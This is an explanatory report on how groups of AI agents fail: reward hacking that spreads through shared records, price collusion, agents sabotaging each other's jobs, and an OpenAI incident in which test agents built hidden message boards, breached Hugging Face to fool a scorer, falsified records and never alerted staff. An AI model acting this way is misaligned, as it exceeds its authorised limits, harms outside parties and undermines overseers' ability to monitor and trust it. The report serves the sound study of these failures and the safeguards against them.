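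Li also points to a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but an owner might reconnect an agent promptly and still let it write its own posts.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that people steered 15 to 20 per cent of active posters and that most of the others were fully autonomous. The estimate covers 4,217 agents, after the researchers removed a large amount of spam. It relies partly on what owners disclosed in their agents' profiles, so an agent whose owner didn't disclose steering it could have been counted as autonomous.

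The disagreement is partly about what autonomy means. 10a Labs stresses that people write the files that set each agent's personality, opinions and posting rules, so an agent can post without a prompt and still do what its owner designed it to do. Riegler likewise said that the worst accounts in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* "were instructed to have this behaviour."

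A malicious post affects an agent that reads it in the same way whoever wrote it, but authorship matters a lot when measuring spread. The average Moltbook owner had nearly 90 accounts, and one person posting the same text from all of them would look like many agents spreading it to each other. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people and agents try to plant instructions, but it doesn't reliably show how far agents spread them unaided.

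### Private data

Private information can spread without anyone making a mistake or planting an instruction. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent had told the supplier's sales agent about the dentist's latex allergy. The sales agent saves this in the customer file, where a marketing agent finds it. The marketing agent then asks another company's agent for a quote on allergy products and names the dentist. After the first message, no agent has a record that the clinic shared the information for one order only.

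A secret also spreads more easily than an error in one respect, because an agent can reject a wrong price but has a secret as soon as it receives it. The chance of acceptance is therefore effectively 1. If each agent has 10 contacts, R exceeds 1 when each tells more than one contact in ten.

Models have a poor record of judging when to withhold information. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time in contexts where people would not, and ChatGPT did so 57 per cent of the time. Those models are now very old. The tests also measured disclosure by a single model, so they help estimate how likely an agent is to pass information on, but not how many agents it would then pass through.

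Secrets also leak in live deployments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found working secrets on Moltbook, including API keys and login tokens, which programs use as passwords. Thousands of agents could read them, and the posts stayed up because the site had hardly any effective moderation. An owner who learns of the leak can cancel a key, which isn't possible with a leaked medical fact.

Structured handoffs are the most useful of the ordinary safeguards here. An order form with a field for "material" and none for comments lets the clinic exclude latex but gives it no obvious place to enter a diagnosis. A source label reading "for this order only" would work only if the supplier's agents, and every agent they deal with, honoured it. Using different models for different agents helps little, since a single careless agent can pass the diagnosis on. An observer who watched only the marketing agent would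 see nothing unusual, because that agent uses its own company's customer file every day.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Habits can also spread between agents. Vaid studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents using six commercial models. That total counts an agent that worked through three rounds three times, and about 16,000 of the 20,111 ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

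Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Breaking these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' previous code, which marked anything that passed the visible tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

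In the first round, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

This suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, and some of them said so in their reasoning. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record, 34 per cent still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

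Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first problem's record, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent against 32. Handing over brief notes without the conversation therefore seems to remove most of the habit, although the same kind of summary helped to preserve the false contact list.

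Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' previous code, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time. On one programming problem, the share of cheats grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread evidently depends on the task as well as the connections between agents, and two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

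### What slowed the cheating

Vaid tried several small changes to what agents saw. Unless the table names another model, the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record says an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Record admits that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| The same admission, with gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Record says it is for information only, with gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
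| An honest agent's note in the record, beside an accepted cheat | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, beside an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |

Labels explaining where the code came from or what the record was for did little to reduce cheating. Warnings in the chat did much more, but only if they came early. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when nobody had yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already listed it as accepted. In one experiment with unlabelled records, the number of cheats fell from 61 out of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second.

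Vaid's main recommendation is therefore that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. This would prevent the false label from appearing. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a network of mixed models, such agents could block some of the paths by which a cheat spreads. Choosing them by brand would be a mistake, though, because Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

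A person watching one of the cheating agents would have seen it write code to satisfy a particular test, and would probably have blamed the model. But the same model tested alone would have behaved well more than nine times in ten, so they might have concluded that the cheating was a rare lapse. The cause was in the shared record, and only someone who read that record alongside the agent's trace could have found it.

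All of this evidence comes from experiments on programming tasks with a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The closest live parallel is the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, which METR (2026) investigated. No one knows how often a first cheat arises in ordinary deployments. Once one does, the company's own automated check may spread it, because many coding systems accept whatever passes their tests and keep the result where the next agent will read it.

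## Harms that arise when agents respond to one another

Agents can cause harm even when none of them makes a mistake, obeys a planted instruction or copies a teammate's cheating. Each agent responds sensibly to what the others do, but their responses together produce an outcome nobody asked for.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without a message

Price collusion is the best-studied example. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each makes a profit of $10,000 a week while both keep their prices high. If one shop undercuts the other, it makes $16,000 in the first week. Then its rival notices and cuts its own price, and both make $4,000 a week from then on.

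Undercutting therefore gains the shop $6,000 once and costs it $6,000 in every later week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the shop cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. If δ is 0.9, $10,000 next week counts as $9,000 now. Write π_C for the weekly profit when both shops keep prices high, π_D for the profit from undercutting and π_N for the profit when both compete. Then:

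- keeping the price high is worth π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + … = π_C / (1 − δ)
- undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

With amounts in thousands of dollars, this is (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the later losses of 6 a week are discounted to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, which cancels the gain of 6.

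Each shop only needs to see the other's price and expect the other to respond to a price cut with its own, so the two never have to contact each other. The condition shows that high prices can last, but not that they will arise, because two shops that always compete also have no reason to change.

Faster reactions make collusion easier. A shop with a weekly δ of 0.4 would undercut a rival that changes its prices once a week. If the rival responds within a day, the relevant δ is the daily one, which is 0.4^(1/7), or about 0.88, so undercutting no longer pays. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers whose algorithms respond quickly to each other's prices. In every equilibrium, both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

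Adding sellers, by contrast, makes high prices harder to sustain. If four shops shared the same total profits, each would make 5 with high prices and 2 under competition. If a shop could still make 16 by undercutting the others, it would keep its price high only if δ were at least 11/14, or about 0.79.

### Evidence from petrol stations and pricing games

The best live evidence comes from German petrol stations, which used older pricing software rather than language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the software's effects after it became widely available in 2017. Stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed,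 margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put that last increase at almost 40 per cent in a summary article of the same name. After adoption, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Immediate matching makes undercutting unprofitable. But Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively, and couldn't see whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have helped to coordinate them.

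Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude when setting prices. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was software.

Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. With the version that mostly repeated the profit goal, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower with the other version, which reminded agents that undercutting usually sells more. The researchers later found above-competitive prices with GPT-5.2 as well.

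To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. This raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Agents also punished price cuts, but only mildly. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a $1 cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next round. The formula above assumes a permanent price war, so it is more useful for explaining why high prices can last than for describing what these agents did.

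Automated pricing doesn't always raise prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested several simpler learning algorithms in pairs. Only one type priced above the competitive level, and only when it faced a copy of itself.

Language models vary too. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) scored the profits of nine models on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three, while GPT-5 scored 0.56 and 0.27. Most of the open models charged so little that they earned less than the competitive profit. The three-seller averages are rough because they come from six runs per model, but the decline fits the arithmetic for larger markets.

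Agents that can talk to each other may agree on prices outright. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Fish and colleagues also cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents used the available communication channels to collude.

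### What logs can show about collusion

A log of the sellers' private channel would have exposed their agreement. In the version without a channel, the prices matched exactly even though a message log would have been empty, so an empty log isn't proof that sellers are competing.

A log of an agent's reasoning may reveal more. Lee and Park found that the collusive Claude models described cooperative intentions and then priced accordingly, so a regulator reading their reasoning could have recognised the coordination. GPT-5 priced above the competitive level but was harder to catch, because it gave the most accurate account of which prices it was responding to. An auditor looking for mismatches between its reasoning and its behaviour would have had little reason to investigate.

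The safer conclusion from these results is that an accurate account of an agent's reasoning doesn't rule out collusion. Lee and Park go further than the results in their subtitle, where they say that monitoring agents' reasoning cannot detect collusion.

An investigator has to examine the prices themselves, preferably with data on costs and demand, because two kettle shops might also raise their prices together when the manufacturer does. Lee and Park acknowledge that even with market-wide data, the investigator may not be able to tell which agent was responsible.

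Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but they do not report collusion by any of these tools. The evidence of collusion among language-model agents comes from experiments, while the evidence from live deployments concerns older software.

### When agents share a limited resource

Agents that share a limited resource can leave all their principals worse off. Suppose ten researchers share a computing budget of 50 units, and each has a job that needs 10. The budget is enough to finish five jobs. If all ten agents start at once and use it at the same rate, it runs out with every job half done, and nobody gets a result.

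GovSim, a 2024 simulation, tests whether agents can use a shared resource sustainably. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that such tests measure points in a game rather than outcomes for users. It uses simulations closer to real deployments, in which each user has an agent and the agents' requests compete.

In one of these, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result.

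| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse, and their lower scores were most closely associated with spending on unfinished jobs. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted also fell, from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

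Some agents improved the group's result by interfering with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a monitor that measured only total output would have given the interfering agents better ratings.

Messages helped with the budget, but they didn't help with every task. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and in 70 per cent with them. Without direct messages, the agents could still read shared patient notes. In another simulation, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. A user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs,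 depending on the model. A reviewer who saw the request in a complete message log might have assumed that the agent had taken it into account.

Paliskara and colleagues found that the best remedy depended on the problem. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders unchanged, 46 per cent succeeded. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent, but allowing only a lead agent to check out raised it only to 47 per cent. In the budget simulation, adding a lead helped at every team size, especially when the lead was told to rank jobs by value.

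Comparing teams of agents to a single agent is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the single agent sees everyone's requests. Colleagues might accept sharing an agent this way, but competing companies probably wouldn't.

Agents can also use up a resource just by requesting it. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Users' agents already share codebases and computing clusters in live deployments, but the evidence that they waste or exhaust these resources comes from simulations.

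### When agents react in step

Good information can make crowding worse if every agent responds to it in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B could complete two, so the group could have finished in two rounds.

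When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, the same thing happened in all 12 groups running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna:

1. All 16 agents chose A, which completed six jobs. B was idle.
2. The ten rejected agents all switched to B, which completed two. A was idle.
3. The remaining eight all returned to A, which completed six.

Two jobs were still waiting after three rounds. Each agent's switch to the idle server was sensible, but would have worked only if most of the others had stayed where they were. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried server A again, and the work finished sooner.

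In another test, server A had recovered from a failure and nine jobs were left. After learning that one request to A had succeeded, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it. A completed six jobs while server B sat idle, although the two servers could have completed eight. If each agent had independently chosen A with 75% probability, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues found unused capacity with all five models they tested. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread their requests more evenly when each agent in a group was given a different number, without explaining why.

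Agents are especially likely to act alike when they run on the same model with similar instructions. In one of Anthropic's coding experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Anthropic expects agents in live use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on models from different companies.

A feedback loop forms when each reaction triggers another. Suppose that every 1 per cent fall in a share price leads trading programs to sell enough to cause a further fall of 0.8 per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to a total of 5 per cent (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), even if each program follows a prudent rule for limiting its losses.

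The 2010 flash crash, in which US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of their losses within minutes, may have involved a feedback loop between trading programs, though none of them was a language-model agent. A joint report by two US regulators emphasised a large automated sale of futures contracts and the way other traders' programs reacted to it. The exchange where the sale took place disputed that account, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash. The cause was disputed even though the market had unusually detailed records.

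Anthropic produced a different kind of loop by giving three agents incompatible tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage, such as disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down competing processes. The sabotage was plainly misbehaviour, but the conflict began with three legitimate instructions. Newer models coped better, with 98 per cent of Claude Mythos 5 runs ending in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

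Anthropic says that behaviour it saw in a real deployment inspired this test, but it doesn't describe the case. Escalation between language-model agents has therefore apparently occurred in live use, while the evidence that they make the same choices at the same time comes from experiments.

### When each agent leaves safety to the others

A team can also fail because every agent keeps to its own job. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens among agents.

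In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to decide how to balance them.

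In some runs, a single agent built a program to detect sepsis, and in others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

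The researchers then had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. In the table, the first column of figures shows each arrangement's lead over the ordinary team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points and averaged across models. The second shows how much of that lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours.

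| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. But the researchers did not control the three behaviours directly, so another difference between the runs could explain part of the result. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

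The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made coders more cautious without making them test more. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

Several more obvious measures didn't work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work (even with a focus on safety), and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A company could therefore add many reviewers and still have nobody checking the finished product.

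All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Srinivasan and colleagues also caution that staying within an assigned task is often the right behaviour, since an agent that acts outside it can also cause harm.

There is little evidence from outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the OpenAI agents that used the message board in July 2026. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this apparent inaction, but the other agents may also have seen nothing wrong.

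### Whether existing institutions can cope

A sceptic could reply that all these failures are familiar. Companies formed cartels, farmers overgrazed common land and committees neglected problems long before AI agents existed. Societies responded with competition law, quotas, trading pauses and managers who are accountable for the result.

The experiments partly support this view. The remedies that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues, a responsible lead and a written specification, are familiar to project managers. Paliskara and colleagues got good results by making clear to agents whose work mattered most. The law also covers some of the new cases. Clark and Ershov report that competition authorities need no new powers when companies explicitly agree to collude through their algorithms. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies that "'The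 model did it' is not compliance."

Anthropic argues that current institutions assume people can supervise at human speed. If agents spent a shared budget overnight, a manager who checks it each morning would find out too late. But software can enforce a spending limit or pause a market within milliseconds, so speed is mainly a problem where nobody has set up such controls.

The number of agents also matters, because a regulator that can question the owners of three petrol stations would struggle to investigate thousands of small sellers whose agents change prices all day. If many of those agents run on the same few models, they may also respond to an event more uniformly than the same number of people would. Anthropic adds that agents have no reputation to lose. Their principals usually do, at least on a marketplace where they can be identified, so this argument is strongest on the open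 web.

The most serious difficulty is that the principals may never have told their agents to collude, which is the instruction an institution would look for. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it said it would not. A careful merchant could receive that assurance, tell an agent to maximise profit and still end up charging collusive prices. Competition authorities have traditionally looked for communication between companies, and here there is none. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law in most jurisdictions. Campedelli classes collusion that distorts a market without breaking an explicit rule as deviant but not unlawful.

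The sceptic is therefore mostly right about agents within one company, where somebody has the authority to appoint a lead agent or ration a budget. The sceptic's argument is weaker when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues point out that no single organisation's controls can address some failures between organisations. For example, the owners of the two kettle shops could each read their own agent's full log and find no instruction to collude and no message to a competitor.

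## The agents' message board at OpenAI in July 2026

The best-documented case of a large unobserved interaction between agents happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. It falls somewhere between an experiment and a live deployment, because OpenAI had planned the test but not the interaction, and the agents harmed outside companies by breaking into their systems.

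OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it tested them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, without internet access or any way to contact the others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

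### From the first message to the alarm

The agents installed software through a shared internal service, and some discovered they could also use it to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the July events for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. The table combines its dates with OpenAI's.

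| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the resulting message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using an improvised board, and the test continues |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the shared service, and staff rebuild it, which erases the board |
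| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, evening | An agent posts the first message on a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related activity reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

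Three hours after the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public report that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

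Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, ending the attack a week before OpenAI knew about it.

### Where monitoring failed

OpenAI controlled every agent, the shared service and the logs. Monitoring should be easiest under this arrangement, called singular governance, but all four failures described at the start still occurred to some degree.

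The failure to read the agents' traces probably did the most damage, because the traces included written reasoning in which the agents were often blunt about what they were doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskier. It says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

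The intrusion took longer to explain because Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder and OpenAI had the intruder's logs, but neither company knew that the two were connected. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its own data. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised them from its own investigation.

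According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the message board, which another team at OpenAI had seen in May.

The alert on 19 July is an example of review that came too late, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. It was also partly luck, because it concerned agents' interference with OpenAI's own systems, interference that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, the company might have taken longer to find the link.

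Missing records were a smaller problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they eventually had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board.

The alert on 27 June doesn't fit any of the four categories well. Staff looked at a usable record two weeks before the break-in, recognised that agents were using an improvised board and advised that the test did not need to stop. They had much of the relevant information in time but misjudged its importance. Better logs would not have helped, but a rule requiring staff to stop a test until somebody explains such behaviour might have.

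### Why the agents gathered

The agents that looked for help were mostly the ones that could not do their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, a task from the unsolved group was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

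Some of these tasks may have been just very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent assigned one of those programs had no legitimate way to succeed, and agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its commercial products allow, and many ran for several days. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to end up on the board. This would be expected if agents tried the permitted methods first and looked for others once those had failed.

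The third cause was training. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks the model generalised from its training in authorised collaboration. That explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

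OpenAI later searched one of the model's training runs for unauthorised communication. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

There were other boards besides the July one. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create message boards since at least May.

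### An attack that gained nothing

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs on the first night and received full marks. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's published paper and assumed that a scorer would make this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this scorer so that they could fool it.

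This finding revised OpenAI's first public account, in which the models were seeking the test solutions. Both accounts may be partly right. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

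Belonging to the board strongly predicted whether an agent would join the attack. Of the 533 agents already active there when it began, more than 90 per cent took part, though some only briefly. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, agents seem to have treated other agents' behaviour as permission.

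Agents also took instructions from each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

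### Why no agent alerted staff

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person. They found three to six that considered it and none that did.

Many of the agents probably saw that something was wrong, since agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not intended. Diffusion of responsibility explains their failure to report it better than ignorance does. One agent, for example, noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them and decided that this was not its task.

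A more practical explanation is also possible: the agents saw no easy way to reach a person, and some took their concerns to the board instead. One agent proposed emailing a real researcher for access to a dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. These agents could evidently respond to an objection, but nobody knows whether they would have reported problems to staff if OpenAI had given them a channel for doing so.

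### What the outside investigators could not establish

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The extra visits changed the findings. On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They received a nearly complete set only on the third visit, when they also learned that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of transcripts.

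To check that the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and found the agent behind 99 of them. That is strong evidence, though with a sample this size the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent.

At two minutes each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 290 working days to read, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a process that one researcher jokingly called a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one failed to point out that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. Some of the agents that took part in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues say that they cannot rule out that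 the model misled them.

The falsified records that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, which the agents apparently made to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find, so the fact that the investigators found none is only moderately reassuring.

The agreed scope excluded several important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company handled the incident, and what the agents did after 13 July. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point this out. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions with a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting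 investigators.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders have to rely entirely on OpenAI and the investigators for what it said. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, which makes it hard to blame the incident on vague wording.

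### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output, but they would have flagged honest attempts at ExploitGym too, because it consists entirely of hacking.

The stronger evidence concerns "auto-review", a mode of OpenAI's coding product Codex in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. OpenAI applied it to transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. In a separate experiment, Codex's standard software and instructions in some cases cut the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its previous level.

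OpenAI calls both results preliminary. It does not say how many transcripts it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions. It also chose transcripts it already knew to be bad. The claim is plausible, but so far only OpenAI has tested it.

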